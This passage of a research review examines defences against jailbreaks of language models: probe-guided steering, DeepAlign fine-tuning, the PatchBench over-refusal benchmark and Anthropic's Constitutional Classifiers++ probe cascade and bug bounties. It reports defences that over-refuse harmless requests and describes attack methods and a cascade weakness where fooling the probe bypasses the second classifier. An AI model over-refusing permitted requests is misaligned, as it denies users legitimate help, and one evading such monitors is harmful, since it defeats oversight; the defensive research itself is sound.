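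The small-network defence changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by at most 0.1 points on any model, while fine-tuning lowered it by up to 1.9 points. But Kirch and colleagues chose the steering settings for their small effect on MMLU, so the result is better evidence that suitable settings exist than that the method is safe by default. They also required at least 90% of answers to pass a grammar check, because the judge does not count gibberish as a successful attack, which would make a broken model look secure. The check looks for things like a verb with a subject, so a fluent refusal to help with homework would pass. They did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission for a method that steers every prompt.

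Kirch and colleagues infer from the gap between the small network and the linear probe that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear. Their follow-up test weakens this argument. When they trained the probes on the middle layer alone, the linear probe cut average compliance to 13.2% and the small network only to 16.2%. They did not hold MMLU constant in that test, but the small network's advantage clearly depends on how the probe is trained.

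### Failure on unseen attack types

An attacker can use a method that the developer has never seen, and here the probes do badly. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and trained a new probe for each, leaving that attack out of the training data. They then tested the probe on the missing attack. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Linear | Small network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
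| Gemma-7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Except for Ministral's, these averages are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and the probes did worse than that on many individual attacks. The averages also seem to include one result with no attack left out, so the true figures may be slightly lower.

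Random guessing is probably too low a baseline, because the held-out sets appear to contain all 300 prompts for an attack instead of equal numbers of successes and failures. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time, so a rule that always predicts failure would be at least 86% accurate. The probes' low accuracy of 55% to 64% would then be due largely to false alarms on attacks that failed. The imbalance might also explain part of Ministral's better scores, since some attacks succeed on it most of the time. Kirch and colleagues attribute those scores to Ministral's lack of safety fine-tuning.

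They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, and that no single jailbreak direction covers them all. They add that a universal feature could exist that these probes are too simple to find.

Another possible explanation is that the probe only identifies which attack was used. On Ministral, AIM succeeds over 90% of the time, while several encodings almost never do, so a probe can predict success fairly well by associating each attack with its usual success rate. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting whether a new attack would succeed, even if all jailbreaks worked through the same mechanism. Testing how well a probe separates successes from failures *within* one attack type would help to distinguish the two explanations.

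Under either explanation, a probe's high accuracy on known attacks is weak evidence that it will be accurate on a new one. This applies to any probe that has to work on live traffic, including Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini. Pushing activations towards refusal could still work where the probe's predictions are poor, but Kirch and colleagues did not test whether steering with a probe trained without examples of an attack would protect a model against that attack.

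### Subtracting a single jailbreak direction

A small project for an AI safety course got a result that seems to conflict with this. It used Gemma 2 2B and one forbidden question, about hacking into someone's email account. The project computed a direction by taking the mean activation on 256 conversations where a jailbreak got the model to answer, then subtracting the mean activation where the model refused the same question asked directly. It then subtracted this direction from the model's activations.

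Attack success fell from about 60% to 0% on a test set of 256 other conversations, which included 18 families of jailbreak prompts absent from the training data. But refusals of harmless Alpaca instructions rose from 3% to 19%. The steered model turned down requests for a rhyming poem and for a list of technology companies in San Francisco.

This is weak evidence for a universal jailbreak direction. Only one of the two sets of conversations contains jailbreak prompts, so the direction may mostly reflect their presence. The experiment used only one forbidden question, so the result may not extend to other requests. The model also refused a fifth of ordinary instructions, so it may be refusing for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Erasing the direction altogether raised attack success to between 85% and 97%, depending on the judge, rather than lowering it as one might expect. The project found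 no explanation for this.

An undergraduate thesis by Xu (2026) reports a smaller trade-off on Llama-3.2-1B. Changing the activations early in the answer blocked 11 of 14 harmful outputs and left all 50 harmless ones intact. With only 50 harmless outputs tested, the true rate of damage to harmless answers could still be around 6%.

### Harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise

Another approach is to ask whether the model's activations still contain the information a probe needs after a jailbreak disguises the request. They clearly do when the request is undisguised. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues used simple classifiers to show that models learn to distinguish malicious inputs from normal ones during pre-training, before any safety training.

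In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind LLM-VA, tested probes on disguised requests. They rewrote harmful AdvBench requests as harmless ones with similar wording, then applied the same jailbreak to both versions so that a probe could not tell the two apart by detecting the jailbreak. The jailbreaks were DRA, which scrambles a request and has the model reconstruct it, and Code Attack, which hides the request in a programming task.

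A linear probe at the last prompt token in Llama-3-8B was almost perfect on plain requests, but its accuracy fell to around 80% on disguised ones, with ten times as many errors. Zhang and colleagues trained on only 10% of the prompts, probably about 100 examples. More training data might recover some of the lost accuracy, although 10% was enough for plain requests.

In the original model, harmful and harmless answers to jailbroken prompts became harder to separate after the harmful details began to appear, though one would expect the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found this by collecting both kinds of answer and training a separate probe for each token position and layer. They also added a third attack, FLRT, which optimises a long prompt against the model. The harmful details began about 16 tokens into the answer for FLRT and about 187 tokens in for Code Attack.

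They argue that safety training teaches models to decide whether to refuse within the first few tokens and then stop checking. They also measured the probability Llama-3-8B gave to each token of a harmful answer. The safety-trained version gave the first token a very low probability, but it gave the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as the version without safety training. This is consistent with SafeSwitch, whose harmfulness probe also became less accurate once the model had started answering. Reading later tokens would therefore not easily fix a probe that misses disguised prompts.

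### DeepAlign: fine-tuning the model to keep the difference visible

The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, DeepAlign, changes the model's weights and uses no probe while the model runs. For each harmful request, they have the model answer the rewritten, harmless version. They then splice the two conversations together: the harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and the rest of the harmless answer. Training moves the activations on this spliced text in the direction

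(activations in the harmless conversation) − (activations in the spliced one)

with both terms taken from the original model. A second part of the training keeps activations on fully harmless conversations close to what they were. The model thus learns to turn back towards a safe answer after a harmful start.

The table gives attack success on AdvBench for Llama-3-8B, alongside Circuit Breaker, the weight-changing method that Han and colleagues also used for comparison.

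| Attack | No defence | Circuit Breaker | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Code Attack | 89.8% | 45.2% | 0% |
| DRA | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CipherChat (coded text) | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 30.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| FLRT | 94.6% | 81.0% | 6.0% |
| SCAV (alters activations directly) | 66.9% | 59.2% | 7.9% |

DeepAlign also slightly reduced over-refusal. Refusals fell from 11.9% to 10.1% on a sample of OR-Bench and from 84.5% to 81.5% on its hard subset, while Circuit Breaker raised them to 53.7% and 99.2%. The AlpacaEval win rate dropped by half a point, and about 0.5% of answers contained nonsense.

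Zhang and colleagues then adapted FLRT to target the layers that DeepAlign had changed. On 100 requests, the adapted attack succeeded 2% to 7% of the time against Llama-3-8B, depending on the settings. This is a harder test than the one Kirch and colleagues ran, but other types of adaptive attack might work better.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues extended the tests to nine attacks and more models in the final version of the paper, *Bleeding Pathways* (NDSS security conference, 2026). They report that attack success was near zero or very low throughout, and that performance on standard tasks fell by less than 1%.

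DeepAlign may also make a model easier to monitor. After the fine-tuning, linear probes separated harmful from harmless answers better at later tokens, where the two had been less distinct in the original model. Zhang and colleagues measured this on answers written by the original model because they had too few successful jailbreaks of the defended one. They did not add a probe-based defence to DeepAlign.

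## PatchBench: an outside test on prompts close to known failures

Most of the over-refusal figures for CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer come from researchers who were testing a method of their own. In October 2026, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, based at École Polytechnique near Paris, published *PatchBench*, which compares all three and doesn't propose a rival. They tested the methods on harmful requests that a particular model had answered and on harmless requests that resemble them. These are the prompts on which a method is most likely to confuse harm with the appearance of harm. (The paper calls steering "activation patching", a term that usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another.)

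### Collecting the failures

A defence can't improve on a prompt that a model already refuses, so Canesse and colleagues looked for prompts that each model answered. They started with RedBench, a collection of 37 public datasets, and cut its 27,870 prompts to 15,314 by hand, removing duplicates, malformed items and prompts with little harmful intent. They ran the remaining prompts on eight open models from four developers. WildGuard, an open classifier that labels whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal, marked 6,380 of the 122,512 responses (about 5%) as harmful answers.

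A judge model then compared pairs of these answers from the same model and picked the more harmful one. Canesse and colleagues used the results to rank each model's answers by Elo rating, a system also used for chess players. They reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand and kept the 50 that gave the most usable help. The final set has 400 failures, of which 38.5% concern weapons, 36% cyber attacks and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

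The paper calls these jailbreak failures, but the two examples it prints are undisguised questions. The results may therefore reflect gaps in the models' safety training more than their resistance to jailbreaks.

### Harmful variants and harmless neighbours

For each failure, Mistral Large, a language model, wrote 29 related prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, three changes of punctuation, one swap of upper and lower case, and three versions with spelling or grammar mistakes;
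- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure;
- 5 harmless prompts with the same alarming words.

Suppose the failure was "How do I pick my neighbour's lock without leaving marks?" (an invented example). A harmless prompt with the same structure might be "How do I paint my neighbour's fence without leaving drips?" A harmless prompt with the same alarming words might be "Why do burglars pick locks instead of breaking windows?"

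Canesse and colleagues report two scores. The harmful neighbour correction score is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, counting the original failure and its 19 variants. The benign neighbour preservation score is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it does not refuse. With 50 failures per model, the scores cover 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. WildGuard classifies which responses are refusals. Any other response to a harmless prompt counts as an answer, even if it is wrong or garbled.

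### Results on four models

The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless neighbours answered. Higher is better for both.

| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
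| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

Without steering, the models refuse 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, even though each set is based on requests that the model had answered. A small change in wording often restores a refusal.

On Llama, every method works well against the harmful prompts, raising refusals from 31.2% to between 81.5% and 88.5%. But the share of harmless neighbours answered falls from 97.1% without steering to 73.8% with AlphaSteer, 70.8% with CAST, 65.3% with AdaSteer and 47.8% with always-on steering. Compared with AlphaSteer, AdaSteer raises refusals by 0.8 percentage points on the harmful prompts and 8.5 points on the harmless ones.

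CAST uses the same refusal vector and strength here as always-on steering, so the difference between them comes mostly from the gate. On Llama, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts by 88% as much as always-on steering did, and refusals of harmless prompts by 53% as much. This implies that the gate fired on roughly nine in ten harmful prompts and half of the harmless neighbours. The same calculation for Hermes 2 Pro, using Lee and colleagues' own results, gave 81% and 1.5%, but their harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. A gate can therefore make very few errors on ordinary instructions and still fire on about half of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

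On the other models, some methods do less damage. On Mistral, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer reduce the harmless answer rate by only 3 to 4 points, though they stop fewer harmful prompts than they do on Llama. On Gemma, AdaSteer raises harmful refusals from 18.2% to 87.6% and reduces the harmless answer rate by 12 points. Always-on steering gives about the same protection there but reduces that rate by 70 points. AlphaSteer has the best result in the table on Qwen, where it raises harmful refusals to 92.5% and reduces the harmless answer rate by 4.4 points.

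It is unclear whether Llama is worst affected because of the model, the prompts or both. Each model has its own 50 failures, and 58% of Llama's concern cyber attacks, where harmless and harmful requests may be especially alike.

### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

Canesse and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The table shows how many points each method lost on MMLU and on harmless neighbours.

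| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 4.9 / 4.4 | 10.3 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 23.3 | 10.2 / 4.0 |
| AdaSteer | 2.5 / 14.2 | 11.9 / 3.2 | 5.8 / 31.8 | 4.0 / 12.1 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 20.8 / 31.8 | 21.6 / 36.0 | 6.2 / 49.3 | 17.2 / 70.4 |
| CAST | 3.4 / 16.2 | 1.2 / 7.8 | 0.07 / 26.3 | 0.5 / 22.0 |

CAST on Llama loses 0.07 points on MMLU and 26.3 on harmless neighbours. Few exam questions resemble a request for a weapon or a computer virus, so the gate usually stays closed and leaves the model unchanged. MMLU accuracy therefore doesn't reflect how many borderline requests the gate wrongly flags. The test format may also hide refusals, because software for running MMLU often just compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, which gives the model no opportunity to refuse.

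Scores on the harmless neighbours also fail to show some of the damage. Excluding always-on steering, the three results with the smallest losses on harmless neighbours have the three largest losses in the table on general knowledge (MMLU), of 10 to 12 points. Neither AlphaSteer nor AdaSteer has a gate that can leave a prompt completely unsteered, so they can make an answer worse without turning it into a refusal. AdaSteer lowers Mistral's MMLU score by nearly 12 points, but a developer who looked only at the neighbour scores would conclude that it does almost no harm.

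### Refusals caused by words and by structure

The two kinds of harmless neighbour help identify what triggers an unnecessary refusal. If a model refuses the question about why burglars pick locks, it is probably reacting to the words. If it refuses the question about painting a fence, it must be reacting to the form of the request, since the words can't be the reason.

AlphaSteer's losses on Llama come mostly from harmless neighbours with matching structure, not from those with alarming words. Each kind makes up half of the harmless neighbours, so if the alarming words caused no extra refusals, the 23-point overall loss would mean a loss of about 47 points on the prompts with matching structure. CAST's losses come more from matching structure on Llama and more from alarming words on Gemma. Alarming words also cause many of AdaSteer's losses on Llama. Always-on steering does badly on both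 kinds of prompt.

The training data may explain the structural refusals. Canesse and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer and AdaSteer with harmful prompts from their own benchmark and harmless ones from two general collections, Alpaca and COCONOT. If the harmful prompts tend to have a distinctive form, such as asking for five suggestions with all the necessary materials, a classifier can learn the form instead of the harm. SafeSwitch guards against this by training on pairs that share a sentence structure, and its published false alarms were mostly related to words rather than structure.

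Some structural neighbours may also not be harmless. Some of the original prompts are multiple-choice questions, and Mistral Large was instructed to change only the question and leave the answer options unchanged. A model could understandably refuse a harmless question followed by harmful options. Such refusals would inflate the structural losses by an amount that depends on how many failures are multiple-choice.

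### How much weight the results can bear

To test whether the results depend on Mistral Large, Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second set of neighbours. The methods kept the same order on both scores when averaged over the four models, but results for single models changed more. The share of harmless neighbours that Llama answered fell from 70.8% to 60.6% under CAST and rose from 65.3% to 70.4% under AdaSteer, which put AdaSteer ahead of CAST.

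PatchBench reports no error bars, on the grounds that the models' outputs do not vary between runs. That removes one source of noise, but a different 50 failures would have given different scores. The margin of error on AlphaSteer's 73.8% for Llama is about 4 points if the results on all 500 harmless prompts are independent, and about 12 if the ten neighbours of each failure all get the same result. Chance could easily explain the three-point gap between AlphaSteer and CAST on Llama, but not the gap between AlphaSteer and always-on steering.

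Errors by the judge, WildGuard, are a smaller concern. Three people labelled 202 responses, and WildGuard's labels matched their majority vote on 92.6%. It missed 11 of 78 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 of the other 124 responses as refusals, so it tends to undercount refusals. If the same error rates applied to the harmless neighbours, AlphaSteer's true loss on Llama would be about 28 points instead of 23.

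All the methods were tuned the same way, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a new method and old ones with copied settings. The tuning prompts were separate from the test prompts but came from the same groups, including both kinds of harmless neighbour. Tuning therefore penalised refusals of harmless neighbours, but the methods still refused many of them. However, the tuning gave harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, and a public service that receives few attacks would choose settings that refuse less often.

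These are also new implementations that differ in places from the originals. For example, Zhao and colleagues apply both of AdaSteer's pushes at every layer, while Canesse and colleagues apply the push towards refusal from the middle layers on and the push towards compliance only in the last quarter of the layers. AdaSteer's developers might have got better results.

The four main models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ranking of methods changes on a much larger one, so results on small models don't reliably predict which method will work best on a large one. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AlphaSteer has the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts (79.7%) but the lowest answer rate on harmless ones (74.8%). Always-on steering, the most damaging method on the small models, refuses 62.5% of harmful prompts and answers 94.5% of harmless ones. CAST refuses only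 44.6% and answers 94.6%, so its gate lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 18 points and raises the answer rate on harmless ones by only 0.1. The always-on vector was probably weaker relative to this model's activations, which would have left little over-refusal for a gate to prevent.

The harmful variants are mild changes, such as typing mistakes or French translations, which are much easier to handle than role play, coded text or a string of characters optimised against the model. Nobody tested the defences against adaptive attacks. A high refusal score here shows that a method generalises beyond the exact wording of a failure, but not that it would resist a determined attacker.

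### Specificity as a test

*PatchBench* is one way of testing specificity, which means checking that an intervention changes only what it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour stays the same. For a method that adds refusals, this means that the model still answers harmless requests.
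- **Robust specificity:** that related behaviour also holds up on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

For any measure m, PatchBench reports the difference m(steered model) − m(original model), so a large negative number means damage. It also reviews 12 earlier papers on steering, of which eight had tested general specificity, two had tested control specificity and none had tested robust specificity.

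The PatchBench experiments used five methods to make four small models refuse fewer harmless requests, then checked whether the models still refused harmful ones. This is the opposite of a refusal defence, which aims to increase refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score on plain harmful requests started at 0.97 and changed by between +0.01 and −0.10. With a jailbreak prompt in front of the same kind of request, the score started at 0.55 and fell by between 0.19 and 0.30. The score with a jailbreak prompt fell for every combination of model and method, even when the training data included refusals of harmful requests. MMLU accuracy changed significantly in only one case.

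Goyal and Daumé explain this with a plot of the activations, in which harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lie close to harmless requests. Steering that makes the model answer harmless requests therefore also works on harmful ones with a jailbreak prompt. AdaSteer's compliance steering is of this kind, although it made little difference to Llama's resistance in Zhao and colleagues' static tests.

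Other work supports testing more than general knowledge. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal affected nearly every other behaviour it tested, including how much a model flatters its user. The only exception was performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In these terms, *PatchBench* tests control specificity, and it tests general specificity with MMLU. It does not test robust specificity, because the tuning and test prompts are the same kinds of prompts. A suitable test would put harmless requests in unfamiliar forms, such as inside a jailbreak template, and count the refusals.

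*PatchBench* also tests each method at a single strength, so a method can look precise just because it was applied weakly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods over a range of strengths on two Gemma 2 models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They steered towards 500 concepts, such as topics or styles, rather than towards refusal. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. *PatchBench* doesn't include a prompt for comparison, so it can't show whether telling the model to refuse harmful requests would have worked as well.

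Even general specificity depends on the choice of test. Kwon and colleagues compared ALTSTEER with older methods on tests that included XSTest and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The table shows compliance with XSTest's safe prompts, then accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.6% / 74.6% | 96.8% / 82.9% |
| CAST | 87.6% / 0.4% | 93.2% / 1.1% |
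| AdaSteer | 94.4% / 71.8% | 90.4% / 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8% / 73.8% | 74.4% / 82.1% |

CAST barely affected Llama's MMLU score in *PatchBench*, but here it destroys Llama's ability to do school mathematics. AdaSteer does the same to Qwen but not to Llama. SafeSwitch barely affects mathematics but refuses far more of the alarming-sounding questions. On Llama, AdaSteer causes no extra refusals on XSTest, although it lowered the score on harmless neighbours in *PatchBench* by 32 points. The two groups fitted the methods on different data, so part of the disagreement may come from the implementations. A developer choosing between these methods would have to test them on harmless requests from their own users.

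## Constitutional Classifiers++: a probe that screens traffic to Claude

The steering methods that *PatchBench* compares have mostly been tested against static attacks on open models. Anthropic has tested a probe under harder conditions, on live traffic to Claude and against people it paid to find jailbreaks. In its system, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), a probe screens every exchange between a user and Claude and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. If the combined score is too high, the system stops the answer rather than steering the model. It targets only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

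### The first generation

The system's predecessor, introduced in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), guarded Claude with two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's output. They are named after the "constitution" that the researchers wrote to generate training data, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each entry, and the researchers made more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these.

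The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic replaced this design because further testing showed that checking input and output separately misses some attacks that a classifier with access to both can recognise. Its researchers first built a single exchange classifier, which evaluates Claude's answer together with the conversation that led to it, but this used 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one ran only on flagged exchanges. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier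 with a probe.

### A score for every token

Many probes take their input from a single layer, but Anthropic's uses all of them. For each token t, the system joins the activations from every layer end to end into one long vector ψ_t and computes a score:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b, where p(harmful) = sigmoid(z_t)

Using every layer avoids having to choose one, a choice Tsatsos found to be unstable. It also made the probe more accurate. In Anthropic's tests, attack success rose when the probe used fewer layers.

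The scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the researchers averaged each one with the 15 before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +9, the average is −2.25, and the passage still counts as harmless. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Longer windows did worse, probably because they dilute short harmful passages.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested several probes on requests for help with biological weapons. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language-model classifier in the comparison, because the dangerous content can be a tiny part of a long prompt and averaging dilutes it. The same probe with a moving average of token scores performed about as well as a classifier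 2% of the size of the guarded model.

In live use, Constitutional Classifiers++ also uses a moving average:

m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1)

An exponential moving average requires storing only one number, the previous average, whereas a 16-token window requires storing the last 16 scores. With α = 0.5, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, a token's influence halves with each new token.

### Training on labels for whole exchanges

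The probe has to judge unfinished answers, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If an answer opens with harmless background chemistry and later gives instructions for a weapon, the opening is labelled "harmful" too. The training data might also include a harmless exchange with the same opening. A loss that weights every token equally would then pull the probe's output towards p = 0.5 throughout the shared opening, and many harmless answers in live traffic would score close to the threshold.

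Anthropic's researchers instead gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. For an exchange of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), they used

loss = Σ a_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), summed from t = 16 to T

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), with the sum over the same tokens

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for yes-or-no predictions. It equals −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. The weights a_t add up to 1, and the temperature τ sets how unequal they are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very large τ weights all tokens about equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

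For example, averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2 get weights of about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.15, compared with 2.7 under equal weights, because scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 2 is a false alarm, and the loss is 2.1, about three times the 0.7 under equal weights.

This suits a detector that stops answers partway, because one high score is enough to end a harmless answer, and later low scores can't restore it. The probe also can't reduce its loss by scoring everything as harmless. Since the weights always add up to 1, a harmful exchange that scores −4 throughout has a loss of 4.0.

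The first generation's output classifier handled the same problem with a running maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) · sigmoid(z_t) + ω · (highest sigmoid(z_s) up to token t)

During training, ω rose gradually from 0 to 1. The maximum score matches what users experience, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. But when ω = 1, only the highest-scoring token so far affects the probe's updates, so training can be unstable. The weighted loss produced a better probe than either raising ω gradually or using the maximum alone.

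The researchers trained the probe on exchanges from the same synthetic data they used to train the classifiers. They labeled these exchanges with probabilities from a large classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the data did not improve the probe.

### What the probe costs

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* illustrates the cost with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which it takes to have 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A probe on all layers would need

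2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, would need roughly 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token. That is about 21,000 times as much compute as the probe uses, and it would still be 10,000 times as much if the probe had twice as many weights.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a probe also saves time, because its score is available as the model writes each token, while a separate classifier has to process the token first.

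### The cascade

The full system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe uses that model's activations. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system stops an answer when z_final is above zero, and the probe's score is 3. If the classifier's score is −3, the total is 0.3 and the answer stops. If it is −4, the total is −0.15 and the answer continues. To overrule the probe, the classifier's score has to be at least 1.2 times as far from zero. (Claude Fable 5, a later model, hands flagged requests to another model instead of stopping.)

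In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused in live use. The second classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

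total cost = (cost of first stage) + f × (cost of second stage)

where f is the share of harmless traffic that goes to the second stage. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's cost is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With the probe, the first stage costs almost nothing and the total is about 0.055. That is an eightfold saving, the same as Anthropic reports.

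Anthropic also reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier, but the probe is responsible for only part of it. The updated second-stage classifier by itself uses about a third as much compute, largely because of more efficient software. Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Saving compute this way carries a risk, because the second classifier never runs on an exchange that the probe passes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get the probe to score a prompt as clearly safe will also get past the second classifier, however good it is. The low threshold makes this harder, because a request for weapon instructions has to score below the most suspicious 5.5% of ordinary traffic to avoid escalation.

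Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool than other classifiers, since an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that probes might instead prove less robust under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model that the attacker is manipulating. Neither publication reports a test of this on the probe alone. Attackers can't see Claude's activations, so they have to work by trial and error, whereas anyone with an open model's weights can optimise a prompt directly against a probe.

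### Results on a static attack set

Before the human tests of the full system, the researchers evaluated a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges. These came from earlier red-teaming in which people had tried to obtain CBRN information, and none of the training data came from the same people. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They counted an attack as successful if a language-model judge found the answer harmful and the detector never flagged it.

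Attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe about 1.4% of the time, or in roughly 100 exchanges. The probe did better than the small classifier from the first stage of the earlier cascade, and almost as well as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. It did considerably worse with neither the averaging nor the weighted loss. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best.

Many red-teaming attempts fail without any classifier, so the 1.4% does not mean that the probe blocked 98.6% of working attacks. In a sample from Sharma and colleagues' own red-teaming programme, even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. Claude's ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, and the two first-generation classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

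The scoring also favours detectors that run during the answer. An attack counts as blocked if the probe flags any token, even the last one, when the user may already have most of the harmful content. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate attack success.

At the same WildChat threshold, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku-based classifier did. WildChat consists mostly of general conversation, so a threshold that refuses 0.1% of it may refuse a far larger share of a chemist's questions. *PatchBench* found a similar gap between general and borderline questions in CAST. In the first generation, false alarms also increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

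### Combining the probe with a classifier

Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If both miss the same attacks, so will the average. The researchers combined the scores of each pair of detectors as

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together had the lowest attack success, well below that of either alone. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the smaller classifier takes more compute to run, but improved only modestly on either classifier alone.

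To find out why, the researchers compared how the detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two detectors rank the attempts identically and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings did with each other. Anthropic concludes that the probe picks up information that the classifiers miss.

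That may be because the probe uses activations, but the probe also draws on a different and presumably larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. A separate classifier built on Sonnet 4 might also have made different mistakes from the Haiku-based one, but the comparison did not include that pair.

The researchers chose α for each pair by minimising attack success on the test exchanges, so the combinations look better than they would on new attacks. The bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well as the best weights. The production weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are also close to equal.

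On this attack set, a cascade of the two detectors was more robust than the Haiku-based classifier and used a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller on live traffic, where 5.5% of exchanges are escalated, so the classifier uses about an eighteenth of the compute it would need to screen every exchange.

### Human red-teaming

Anthropic tested the system against adaptive attacks by running bug bounties, which pay people for finding security flaws. Participants received eight CBRN questions and access to a guarded model, and tried to find one strategy that would make the model answer all eight. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

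A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. Anthropic calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of the eight answers pass, and a universal jailbreak if all eight do.

Disguising a request and its answer can make the model less capable, so an answer that gets past the screening may still be much less useful than one from an unguarded model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another, both of the kinds that defeated the first-generation classifiers.

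The table shows the results for the old design and its three successors. Costs are relative to the old design.

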